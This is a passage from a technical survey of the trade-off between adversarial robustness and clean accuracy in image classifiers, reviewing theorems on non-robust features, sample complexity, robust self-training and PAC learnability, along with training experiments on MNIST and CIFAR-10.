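Restricted ImageNet groups photographs into a few broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects. Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Mądry's lecture slides, *Machine Learning*, describe a simpler version with only dogs and cats, where the accuracy was 78%. A model that had learned from the animals' shapes would have been wrong almost every time.

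The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in natural images of the target class. A little of the accuracy with random targets may come from robust features, since the perturbation can slightly change those too. This cannot explain the second version, where the robust features point to the wrong class. Several research groups, some initially sceptical, examined the findings in the online journal Distill. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), they could not refute the result, and instead replicated and extended it.

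Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. Using an adversarially trained model, they altered an unrelated image for each training image until the model's internal features for the two matched. A new classifier trained in the ordinary way on the altered images had good clean accuracy and considerable robustness on the original test set. When an ordinarily trained model was used to make the images, the new classifier had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. Both results held when the new classifier had a different architecture from the model used to make the images, so the procedure was not simply copying that model's weights. The robustness of an ordinarily trained model therefore depends partly on which features the data make available.

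#### How general these features are

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tested robust and non-robust features under four ways of training. Non-robust features found by attacking an ordinary supervised classifier became largely useless for self-supervised methods, which learn without labels. The paper concludes that they are shortcuts tied to one kind of training, which is a good reason not to treat them as general properties of cats and dogs. This matters less for clean accuracy, because if a shortcut works on test images, a supervised classifier that loses it will still make more errors unless something replaces it.

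Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, also found evidence without attacking a trained model. They identified directions in the space of CIFAR-10 images along which the images hardly vary. Classifiers given only the components of each image along these directions still had high clean accuracy. A robust classifier cannot use these directions, because a small perturbation can overwrite everything in them.

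These experiments show that images contain useful non-robust features and that ordinary training uses them. Those features may not be necessary for accuracy, however, since robust features might carry the same information. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a distribution on which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, while robust training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

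### Why low-variance directions are costly

Two overlapping normal distributions show how the cost depends on variance. Suppose the classes have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and feature $i$ has variance $\lambda_i$ in both, independently of the other features. The Bayes classifier gives feature $i$ a weight of $\mu_i/\lambda_i$, so a faint signal counts for a lot if it has little noise. For an adversary with an $\ell_2$ budget smaller than the length of $\mu$, Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives the weights with the lowest robust error, in line with earlier results by others:

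$$w_i=\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i+\tau}$$

Here $\tau$ is zero without an adversary and grows with the adversary's budget. Robust classification therefore treats every feature as noisier than it is, which mostly affects the features with the least noise. Ilyas and colleagues had found a similar effect in their Gaussian model, where robust training blends the true variances with a constant.

Suppose one feature has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The Bayes classifier weights them 1 to 40. It has 98.7% clean accuracy but 9.0% robust accuracy at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.2. The best robust classifier has $\tau\approx0.21$ and weights them about 1 to 0.57, which raises robust accuracy to 79.6% but lowers clean accuracy to 85.5%.

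If all features that carry a signal have the same variance, adding $\tau$ only rescales the weights. The two classifiers are then identical, so $\ell_2$ robustness does not reduce clean accuracy.

Kumano applied this to simplified transformers, a type of neural network, that learn each new classification task from labelled examples in their input. Even with unlimited training tasks and examples for each, ordinary training does not reach the lowest possible robust error if the signal lies in directions of different variance. With the same unlimited data, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy under mild conditions. Kumano also trained ordinary six-layer transformers on real photographs. On Caltech-256, a set of everyday objects and animals, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%.

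The theorem extends the conflict that Tsipras and colleagues found to a newer kind of model, but it still assumes normal distributions, which overlap. The photograph results are consistent with the theorem, but a finite experiment cannot show whether the loss of clean accuracy would persist with unlimited data.

### Do gaps between image classes settle the matter?

Yang and colleagues argue that real image classes do not overlap, so an accurate and robust classifier exists by their theorem on class separation. In CIFAR-10, SVHN, MNIST and Restricted ImageNet, they found that training images of different classes were more than the required $2\varepsilon$ apart. On MNIST the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between such images was 0.737, while $2\varepsilon$ was 0.2. On Restricted ImageNet it was 0.180, while $2\varepsilon$ was 0.01, after they set aside a few duplicates and very noisy images.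 Test images were also far from training images of other classes. Yang and colleagues concluded that the conflict between robustness and accuracy is not intrinsic to image classification and that the distribution used by Tsipras and colleagues is unrealistic.

The measurement cannot support this conclusion by itself, because samples from the artificial distribution would pass the same test. In a sample of 50,000 examples with $d=10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.06$, two examples of opposite classes differ in any one weak feature by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Their $\ell_\infty$ distance is at least the largest of 10,000 such differences. The probability that it is below 4 is around $10^{-20}$ for one pair, so even across hundreds of millions of pairs the smallest distance would almost certainly exceed 4, which is more than thirty times $2\varepsilon=0.12$. For CIFAR-10,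 the smallest distance is about three and a half times $2\varepsilon$.

Yet on the artificial distribution, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. In high dimensions, two separately drawn inputs nearly always differ a lot in at least one coordinate, whatever their classes. But an adversary only needs to move an input into a region where another class is much more probable, not onto a known example of that class.

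Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns whole distributions while their measurements concern samples. They argue that close pairs must be rare if none appear in the test sets, so high accuracy and robustness should still be possible on those sets. But some classifier can always label a known, well-separated set of points correctly and robustly, even if the points were sampled from the artificial distribution, and that classifier may still do badly on new points.

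Human vision is better evidence that a robust and accurate classifier exists, since people recognise most objects despite small changes to the pixels. But Tsipras and colleagues note that people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile patterns that people ignore. Human performance therefore shows that a classifier can be both robust and highly accurate, but not that a robust classifier can match the best clean accuracy.

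### Simple models can create the conflict

The loss of accuracy might also come from the kind of model used. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) assumes that robust classifiers exist, because people seem to be robust, and asks whether current models are too simple to represent them.

In his first example, each of $n$ features equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. With $n=22{,}500$, the sum of the features has a mean of $450y$ and a standard deviation of about 150, so its sign is correct about 99.9% of the time. An adversary who can change each feature by 0.5 can move the sum by 11,250, which is more than enough to reverse it. Nakkiran proves that no linear classifier comes close to perfect robust accuracy here. For linear classifiers with weights of 0 or 1, he also proves that

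$$\text{robust error}+(\text{clean error})^{\gamma}\ge1$$

for some constant $\gamma$ that depends on the budget. As the clean error approaches zero, the robust error must approach 100%.

The conflict disappears if the classifier first rounds every feature to the nearer of $+1$ and $-1$. The attack then has no effect, and clean and robust accuracy are both about 99.9%. Rounding works because the altered values, such as 0.5, never occur naturally. In the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, the altered weak features look exactly like natural features of the other class, so no preprocessing can recover the originals.

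Nakkiran's example also shows that a classifier can be robust without a gap between the classes. Either class can produce any combination of $+1$s and $-1$s, so the classes overlap completely, but the rounding classifier is still accurate and robust.

The extra complexity can be far greater than rounding. In another of Nakkiran's examples, the label is a function of a long string of random bits, and no fast algorithm can predict it from the bits better than by guessing. The input contains the bits and one faint feature that reveals the label. An ordinary classifier uses that feature and is always right. A small perturbation destroys the feature, so a robust classifier has to compute the function from the bits, which takes time exponential in the number of bits. Nakkiran concedes that such a distribution is unlikely in nature.

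Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, responded to Yang and colleagues. They agree that well-separated classes guarantee that a robust classifier exists, but prove that for some distributions, a neural network needs a number of parameters exponential in the input dimension $d$ to achieve low robust error on new inputs. This holds even when a flat boundary separates the classes. If the data lie on a $k$-dimensional surface, the number is exponential in $k$ instead. Robustly fitting $N$ training examples takes only about $Nd$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors.

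These results concern the hardest distributions, so they do not show that classifying photographs requires such networks. Yang and colleagues built networks that were both accurate and robust on some of their datasets. Still, a robust classifier may exist that no network of practical size can represent.

### How far robust training moves the boundary

In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) compare the best robust classifier with the Bayes classifier when both can divide the input space in any way, so limits on model size don't matter. They measure the Hausdorff distance between the regions that the two classifiers assign to the same class. This is the greatest distance from any point of one region to the nearest point of the other.

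Within any bounded part of the input space, they prove that this distance is at most

$$C\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ if the Bayes boundary may have corners,}\qquad C\varepsilon\ \text{ if it is smooth}$$

where $C$ depends on the distribution and the number of dimensions $d$, but not on $\varepsilon$. The theorem requires each class to have a continuous probability density, and the difference between the two densities to grow steadily on moving away from the Bayes boundary. The best earlier rate was $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$. For 100 dimensions and $\varepsilon=0.01$, and ignoring the constants, that is about 0.96, compared with 0.1 and 0.01 under the new bounds. A version for finite samples needs a number of examples that is exponential in the dimension.

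Morris and colleagues describe the earlier conflicts between robustness and accuracy as results about linear classifiers, and present flexible classifiers as a way to avoid them. That description fits Nakkiran's first example, but the limit that Tsipras and colleagues proved applies to every classifier.

The two theorems are compatible because a small movement of the boundary can change many predictions. In the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, an input with label $+1$ can have a strong feature of $-1$ and a weak average of 0.03. The Bayes classifier labels this input correctly, but the classifier that uses only the strong feature does not. Subtracting 0.025 from each weak feature would move the input to the Bayes boundary. Mistakes this close to the boundary account for nearly all of the gap between 95% and 99.95% clean accuracy. About 99.9% of inputs lie within an $\ell_\infty$ distance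 of 0.06 of the averaging classifier's boundary, so a guarantee that the boundary moves by no more than 0.06 would hardly limit the loss of accuracy.

The theorems also concern different budgets. The strong feature takes only two values, so it has no density, but blurring it slightly would bring the example closer to the conditions that Morris and colleagues require. Under their bound, the boundaries for a fixed distribution then converge as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, whereas the limit of Tsipras and colleagues applies only when $\varepsilon \geq 2\eta$. The loss of clean accuracy therefore depends on how the budget compares with the useful signals in the data. The relabelling experiment suggests that in photographs even small budgets can reverse many of these signals.

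## Theorems with limited data: why robust learning needs more examples

Even when a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, it may be hard to learn from the available examples. In the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues studied, clean and robust accuracy conflict no matter how much data is available. In most of the models below, one classifier does well on both, and any loss comes from having too little data to find it.

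### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two overlapping normal distributions. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is a $d$-dimensional vector with mean $y\theta^*$ and independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. The vector $\theta^*$ has length $\sqrt d$, so a typical entry has size 1. The standard deviation $\sigma$ may grow with the dimension, up to a constant times $d^{1/4}$.

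A learner can take a single training example and use $w=yx$ as the weights of a linear classifier. Schmidt and colleagues prove that its clean error is at most 1% with high probability. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget $\varepsilon$ of up to 1/4, and with the noise at the top of its range, they prove that the number of examples $n$ needed for low robust error satisfies

$$\frac{c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\;\le\;n\;\le\;c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

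where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. For budgets below about $d^{-1/4}/4$, one example is still enough. The upper limit comes from averaging $y_ix_i$ over the training set. The lower limit applies to every learning algorithm, including neural networks, when $\theta^*$ is itself a random draw from a normal distribution. With fewer examples the expected robust error is almost 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

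Some later accounts omit the square root. For example, in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) give the requirement as proportional to $d$. For an input with a million coordinates, that would overstate the growth by a factor of 1,000.

Suppose $d=10{,}000$, every entry of $\theta^*$ is $+1$ or $-1$, $\sigma=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$. A classifier learned from one example has an average margin of about 10,000 on new inputs, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so its clean accuracy is above 99.9%. The adversary can reduce the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, or about 10,200, so robust accuracy is only about 47%. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights, which limits the reduction to about 5,400 and raises robust accuracy above 99.9%.

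The difference between one example and four is small, but it grows with the dimension. With 100 million coordinates and $\sigma=50$, one example still gives more than 99.9% clean accuracy, while the averaging classifier needs about 120 examples for 99% robust accuracy.

### Where the square root comes from

Averaging $n$ examples leaves an error with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$ in each learned weight. These errors mostly cancel on a clean input, but an adversary can exploit all of them at once. When they dominate the weights, the adversary can subtract about $0.8\,\varepsilon\sigma d/\sqrt n$ from a margin of about $d$. The margin stays positive only if $n$ is larger than roughly $0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$. Since $\sigma^2$ is proportional to $\sqrt d$, the required number of examples is too.

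No other algorithm can do much better. Given the training data, the best estimate of $\theta^*$ has entries of typical size $\sqrt n/\sigma$ when $n$ is much smaller than $\sigma^2$. If the largest entry is below $\varepsilon$, the adversary can subtract the whole estimate from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Given only the training data, the two classes then follow the same distribution, so no strategy beats guessing. The largest of $d$ normal entries is about $\sqrt{2\log d}$ times the typical size, which is why a logarithm appears in the lower limit.

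This attack applies the same change to every input in a class. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the lower bound therefore also applies when the class means shift between training and use, even if no attacker reacts to individual inputs.

Kumano found the same growth for the simplified transformers that learn from examples in their input. When the signal is strong but the perturbation budget is large enough to cancel all but a small, fixed part of it, one labelled example is enough to reach nearly the best clean error, while reaching nearly the best robust error takes a number of examples proportional to $\sqrt d$.

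### The type of data and model

Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all $+1$ or $-1$, each slightly more likely to agree with its class than not. One example is again enough to learn an accurate linear classifier. When the budget is a constant multiple of the signal, a robust linear classifier needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon^2d/\log d$ examples. But if the classifier first rounds each coordinate to $+1$ or $-1$, one example is enough for at most 1% robust error at any budget below 1. The same remedy worked in Nakkiran's first example.

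Most pixels in MNIST are almost black or almost white, so rounding them to pure black or white should help there too. Schmidt and colleagues added a fixed thresholding layer to a small network and found that it needed far fewer training images to become robust. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values, the layer made no significant difference.

They then trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Reaching a given accuracy under attack always took many more training images than reaching the same accuracy on clean inputs. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, adversarial training fitted the altered training images almost perfectly but achieved only 47% robust accuracy on test images, a robust generalisation gap of about 50 percentage points. Clean test accuracy was about 87%.

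These experiments are consistent with the theorem but do not prove that it explains their results. The lower limit applies to algorithms that must work for most values of $\theta^*$. Schmidt and colleagues note that real images may contain less noise, and that a network designed with suitable prior knowledge could need fewer examples.

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett reached a related conclusion in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018) without assuming a particular distribution. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random labels, and it limits how far training loss can fall below test loss. For linear classifiers, they proved that the complexity under an $\ell_\infty$ attack is never lower than without the attack, and that it grows with the dimension unless the designer limits $\|w\|_1$, which determines how much the adversary can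 reduce the margin. In their experiments, penalising $\|w\|_1$ reduced the robust generalisation gap.

### Correctly labelled variants can raise clean error

A shortage of data can also affect clean accuracy, and here the theory applies directly to augmentation. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan and colleagues assume that the labels contain no noise, that a linear function predicts them perfectly, and that no allowed change to an input alters this function's output. Every variant of a training example then has the correct label, unlike the rotated 6 that is still labeled 6, so it seems that adding the variants could only help.

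They show otherwise with a three-weight example. The true weights are $\theta^*=(4,0,4)$, and the only training input is $(0,0,1)$, whose answer is 4. This input doesn't determine all three weights, so the learner uses the interpolator with the smallest $\|w\|_2$, which is $(0,0,4)$.

Augmentation adds the input $(1,1,0)$, whose answer is also 4. It differs from the first input by $(1,1,-1)$, a change that never affects the true answer. The learner must also satisfy $w_1+w_2=4$. The smallest solution divides the 4 equally, giving $(2,2,4)$, whereas the true function puts all of it on the first weight. Augmentation has reduced the error in the first weight from 4 to 2 but created an error of 2 in the second.

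The effect on clean error depends on which inputs are common. Let $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ be the average squares of the first two coordinates, which are uncorrelated. The mean squared errors before and after augmentation are

$$16\,\lambda_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad 4\,(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)$$

If $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda_2=5$, the clean error rises from 16 to 24, but robustness improves. If an adversary can add or subtract $(1,1,-1)$, the original predictor's output moves by 4 and its worst-case error is at least 32. The augmented predictor's output doesn't move, so its worst-case error is also 24.

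For general true weights with $\theta_1^*+\theta_2^*>0$, adding this input raises the clean error exactly when

$$\lambda_2\,(\theta_1^*-3\theta_2^*)>\lambda_1\,(3\theta_1^*-\theta_2^*)$$

If the sum is negative, the inequality reverses. With $\theta_2^*=0$ and $\theta_1^*$ positive, the condition is $\lambda_2>3\lambda_1$. The harm arises because minimising $\|w\|_2$ treats all directions alike, although errors in directions where inputs vary a lot increase the test loss more.

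Raghunathan and colleagues prove a general formula for how augmentation changes error, and they list some cases where it cannot raise clean error. Augmentation has this guarantee if inputs vary equally and without correlation in all directions, or if the augmented data determine every weight. Adding a single input also cannot raise clean error if that input lies along one of the principal directions in which the data vary.

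Their second illustration fits a smooth curve to points on a staircase. With a few ordinary examples, the best fit is nearly a straight line, which predicts well overall. Adding nearby points on each step forces the curve to be flat around them, which makes it swing far from the staircase where data are scarce.

The theorem covers any correctly labelled extra inputs, whether the program draws them at random or searches for the worst ones. Random augmentation can therefore do the same damage as adversarial training, although the theorem does not show which does so more often. Enough data removes the harm because the true function is perfectly robust. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy less as they added labelled images.

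### Robust self-training

The three-weight example also suggests a remedy. The learner lacks answers, but it could find out from unlabelled inputs which directions vary most. Robust self-training, which several papers introduced in 2019 to improve robust accuracy, uses them in two steps:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way on the labelled data, and use it to predict labels for a large set of unlabelled inputs.
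2. Train a second model on both sets, penalising it for errors on the original inputs and on the worst allowed changes to them.

In the linear version, the second model must fit the labelled data, and its predictions must stay the same under all the allowed changes. Of the models that meet these conditions, the second model is the one whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the first model's. In the example, this means minimising $\lambda_1w_1^2+\lambda_2w_2^2$ subject to $w_1+w_2=4$, since both weights are zero in the first model. The solution puts most of the 4 on the first weight, because changing the second by the same amount would alter the predictions more.

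| Method | Weights | Clean error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | (0, 0, 4) | 16 | at least 32 |
| Training with the extra input | (2, 2, 4) | 24 | 24 |
| Robust self-training | (3.33, 0.67, 4) | 2.67 | 2.67 |

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled inputs, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the first model and has a worst-case error equal to its own clean error. This holds even though some of the predicted labels are wrong.

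They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images from Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from. The standard and adversarial models are the two from the break-even calculation, with a budget of 8, and the attack used 20 steps. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that separately penalises errors on clean inputs and changes in the prediction under attack.

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
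|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust consistency training | yes | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust consistency training uses the unlabelled images only to train the model to make stable predictions, without using predicted labels. Its low clean accuracy suggests that predicted labels matter.

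With adversarial training, robust self-training recovered 4.5 of the 7.9 points of lost clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy by 12.7 points. In the linear theorem, it removes the loss entirely. It was still 4.6 points less accurate on clean inputs than standard self-training, which uses the same images. By the earlier break-even calculation, it would be the better of the two if at least about 7% of inputs were attacks. For smaller budgets, Raghunathan and colleagues report that robust self-training beat standard training on clean inputs at every training-set size they tried.

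They also tested rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. "Worst of 10" means training on the worst of ten random draws.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6% | 0.2% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 95.1% | 67.7% |
| Worst of 10 | 95.0% | 73.9% |
| Robust self-training, random | 95.8% | 70.9% |
| Robust self-training, worst of 10 | 95.8% | 75.1% |

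For rotations and translations, random and worst-case augmentation raised clean accuracy slightly and by almost the same amount, but worst-case augmentation gave better robustness. Random draws cover the perturbation set fairly well because only an angle and two shifts vary.

### More data can first widen the gap

The drop in clean accuracy from robust training does not always shrink steadily as the training set grows. Chen and colleagues studied linear classifiers on data from two normal distributions, with the loss $-y\,w\cdot x$ and a limit on the size of each weight. Ordinary training gives each feature $x_j$ a weight of the largest allowed size, with the same sign as the average of $y x_j$ over the training data. Robust training does the same if that average is larger than $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, and otherwise drops the feature.

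With very few examples, dropping a feature raises clean loss only slightly compared with ordinary training, which often gets the feature's sign wrong. With more examples the sign becomes reliable, and dropping the feature raises the loss more. Eventually the average settles near its true value, $\mu$. If $\mu$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, robust training also keeps the feature, and the gap in clean loss between the two methods closes. For one feature with $\mu=1$, a standard deviation of 2, a maximum weight of 1 and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the expected gap is about 0.01 with one example, 0.11 with 16 and less than 0.01 with 100.

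If $\varepsilon$ is larger than every feature's mean, the gap grows with every added example, so this conflict also persists with unlimited data. Chen and colleagues conclude that collecting more data may not be enough. Their theorem concerns a simple loss that keeps falling as margins grow, so a wider gap in loss need not mean a wider gap in accuracy. The theorem is also compatible with the shrinking gap on CIFAR-10, where the training sets may already have been past the peak.

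They found the opposite effect in a regression problem with one weight, normally distributed inputs and a single noisy training example. Ordinary regression divides the answer by the input, which may be close to zero, so its expected clean error is infinite. Worst-case training sets the weight to zero if the input is smaller than $\varepsilon$, so its expected error is finite. In simulations, this advantage disappeared within a few examples, and ordinary regression then did better by a growing margin up to the largest training set tried (20 examples).

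Worst-case training can therefore improve predictions on clean inputs when data are very scarce, by preventing extreme weights. The three-weight example also had only one training input, but augmentation made its predictions worse, so the size of the training set alone does not determine whether the benefit or the harm is larger.

### Adversarial training can lower robust accuracy

With few examples, adversarial training can even reduce robust accuracy, which it is meant to increase. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) proves this for attacks concentrated on the features that identify the class. In the paper's model, the first coordinate is $+r/2$ for one class and $-r/2$ for the other, and the remaining $d-1$ coordinates are noise. The adversary can change only the first coordinate, by less than $r/2$, so a classifier that uses this coordinate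 alone is always right.

The learner doesn't know which coordinate matters. It has fewer than $d-1$ examples and chooses the linear classifier with the largest margin on them. Adversarial training moves every example towards the true boundary by the training budget $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$, which makes the useful coordinate look weaker. With so few examples, the noise coordinates can also separate the classes in the training set, and the classifier relies on them more. For noise with a standard deviation of 1, and with the random part of their formula at its typical value, the robust error at a test budget of $\varepsilon_{\text{test}}$ is about

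$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{test}})(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{train}})}{\sqrt{(d-1)/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This error always rises with the training budget. For 50 examples, 1,000 coordinates, $r=12$ and a test budget of 4.5, ordinary training has a robust error of about 2%. Training with the same budget of 4.5 raises it to about 31%, and raises clean error from almost zero to about 2%.

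Clarysse and colleagues split robust error into ordinary mistakes and predictions that change under attack. Adversarial training reduced the changed predictions but increased ordinary mistakes by more. They saw the same pattern when they trained a network to tell water birds from land birds under the worst-case lighting of the bird. Adversarial training raised robust error with fewer than 200 images and lowered it with more. Motion blur and small black masks on CIFAR-10 images gave similar results. For the masks, searching more thoroughly for the worst case during training increased the harm. Early stopping did not prevent the harm in the bird experiments.

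The theorem requires an attack aimed at the true signal. It also extends to small $\ell_1$ changes, because the most effective attack of that kind puts all of its change into the useful coordinate. It does not cover the usual $\ell_\infty$ attack, which spreads its changes over thousands of pixels.

### What learning theory guarantees in general

All these results assume particular data distributions. Learning theory instead bounds the number of examples that is enough for every distribution, given a fixed class of classifiers. The standard measure of a class's complexity is its VC dimension, $v$, the size of the largest set of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. If some member makes no errors, $v/\alpha$ examples, up to constants and logarithms, are enough to bring the clean error below $\alpha$ with high probability. ERM achieves this by choosing any member that fits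 the training data.

The equivalent for robustness is to choose a member of the class that fits the training data under every allowed change, as adversarial training tries to do. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that this can fail for a class with a VC dimension of only 1, however large the training set. So does every other "proper" method, meaning one that must choose a member of the class.

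Their construction starts with a set of inputs whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Each classifier labels every point $+1$ except for a few, each near a different input. No two classifiers share an exception, which keeps the VC dimension at 1. The learner needs a classifier whose exceptions lie near inputs that never occur, but it cannot tell from a finite sample which unseen inputs never occur.

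A majority vote of any three classifiers avoids the problem. At most one classifier is wrong at any point, so the vote is correct everywhere near these inputs, even though it may not belong to the class. Montasser and colleagues proved that such "improper" rules can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension, whatever the perturbation set. Their bound on the number of examples could grow exponentially with $v$, and *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) still described the known bounds as exponential.

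Two papers removed the exponential dependence on $v$ in 2026. In *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, Montasser (2026) draws many random resamples of the training set, robustly fits a classifier to each and takes a majority vote. The required number of examples is proportional to $v$ when some member of the class has no robust errors. In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) keep each example with probability one half instead of resampling. They obtain the best possible rates whether or not the class has a member with no robust errors, so robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to constant factors.

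This agrees with the two-Gaussian theorem because the guarantees cover the hardest distribution for each task. Linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions have a VC dimension of about $d$, so both ordinary and robust learning may need a number of examples proportional to $d$. The two Gaussians are easier than the hardest distributions, especially for ordinary learning, which needs one example, while robust learning needs about $\sqrt d$.

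A weaker robustness criterion can also reduce the number of examples needed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a class for which probabilistic robustness, which ignores a small share of the allowed changes, requires no more data than ordinary learning.

The 2026 methods may need a lot of computation. Montasser proves that a learner that relies on robust fitting may need as many as $2^{v+1}-1$ separate fits, where $v$ is the VC dimension, however much data it has. That is 2,047 fits when $v = 10$, although for linear classifiers the number grows only in proportion to $v$. The proofs also assume that each fit finds the exact minimum of the robust training error, whereas adversarial training of a neural network only approximates it. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave developing their method into a practical form of adversarial training to future work.

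## Training experiments: adversarial training used as data augmentation

According to the theorems, adversarial training can raise or lower clean accuracy, depending on the data, the perturbation budget and the number of training examples. Training experiments show which happens in practice. Comparing adversarial with ordinary training is enough to measure this effect, but testing the idea of an "ultimate" augmentation also requires a network trained on random changes of the same kind, and few of the experiments include one.

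### Early gains on handwritten digits

Goodfellow and colleagues reported a small improvement on clean MNIST digits. Their baseline network used dropout, which reduces overfitting by switching off random units during training, and it misclassified 0.94% of the test digits. Training on equal parts clean and altered digits, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.25 on a 0 to 1 pixel scale, lowered the error to 0.84%. The difference is ten of MNIST's 10,000 test digits, which could be due to chance.

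Tests on a larger network gave better evidence for adversarial training. Increasing each layer from 240 units to 1,600 caused overfitting under ordinary training and raised the error to 1.14%. With adversarial training, the larger network's error averaged 0.782% over five runs. Adversarial training therefore seems to have made the larger network usable. But the rule for when to stop training also changed, so adversarial training may not account for all of the improvement. Another method had already reached 0.79% without adversarial examples.

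They also tried an $\ell_1$ penalty on the first layer's weights, which resembles $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training in a linear model. A penalty strength of 0.0025 left the network with more than 5% error on its training data, and weaker penalties did not reduce overfitting. They reported only the error on adversarial examples for networks trained with random noise, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on worst-case changes improves clean accuracy more than training on random ones.

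Miyato and colleagues later developed virtual adversarial training, which looks for the small change to an input that most alters the model's prediction. This search needs no label, so the method can also learn from unlabelled inputs. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) reported in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* that adversarial examples had previously improved clean accuracy on small datasets such as MNIST, but on larger ones only when training also used a large number of unlabelled images, as in virtual adversarial training.

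### Clean accuracy and the size of the training set

To test the augmentation argument, Tsipras and colleagues trained networks with and without adversarial training on different-sized subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, and compared their clean accuracy. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and ResNets, a common family of image classifiers, for the other two datasets. They usually limited perturbations to an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.5 for MNIST, 0.314 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for Restricted ImageNet, on a 0 to 1 pixel scale.

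With few training examples, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. The advantage shrank as the training set grew, and eventually the adversarially trained networks became less accurate than the normally trained ones. Tsipras and colleagues found similar results with $\ell_\infty$-bounded perturbations.

They suggest that a small sample may not be enough to learn a good classifier, and that a good digit classifier has to ignore small pixel changes anyway. Adversarial training then adds a useful constraint that the classifier could not learn from so few examples. This constraint may matter less for photographs, which would explain the weaker effect on the other two datasets.

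They also trained on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets with several budgets and tried batches in which half the images were clean. The table gives clean accuracy for some of their $\ell_\infty$ budgets.

| Dataset and budget | Ordinary training | Half clean, half altered | Altered only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 of the pixel range | 99.31% | 99.43% | 99.36% |
| MNIST, 0.3 of the pixel range | 99.31% | 99.17% | 97.37% |
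| CIFAR-10, 2 out of 255 | 92.20% | 90.13% | 89.64% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 out of 255 | 92.20% | 84.72% | 79.57% |

On MNIST with all the training data, the smaller budget still gave a tiny gain, which for mixed batches was 12 more correct digits in 10,000. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell at every budget tested. Even an $\ell_2$ budget of about 0.08 lowered it from 92.2% to 91.8%. Contrary to the augmentation argument, adversarial training therefore does not improve clean accuracy in general.

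Mixing in clean images recovered about 5 of the 12.6 points lost on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%. Training only on altered images therefore explains at most part of the loss. Tsipras and colleagues attribute the rest to useful but fragile features that a robust classifier must give up, as in their theorem. Their curves fit this explanation but do not rule out others, such as difficulty in learning from two kinds of image at once.

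### Random and worst-case choices of the same transformation

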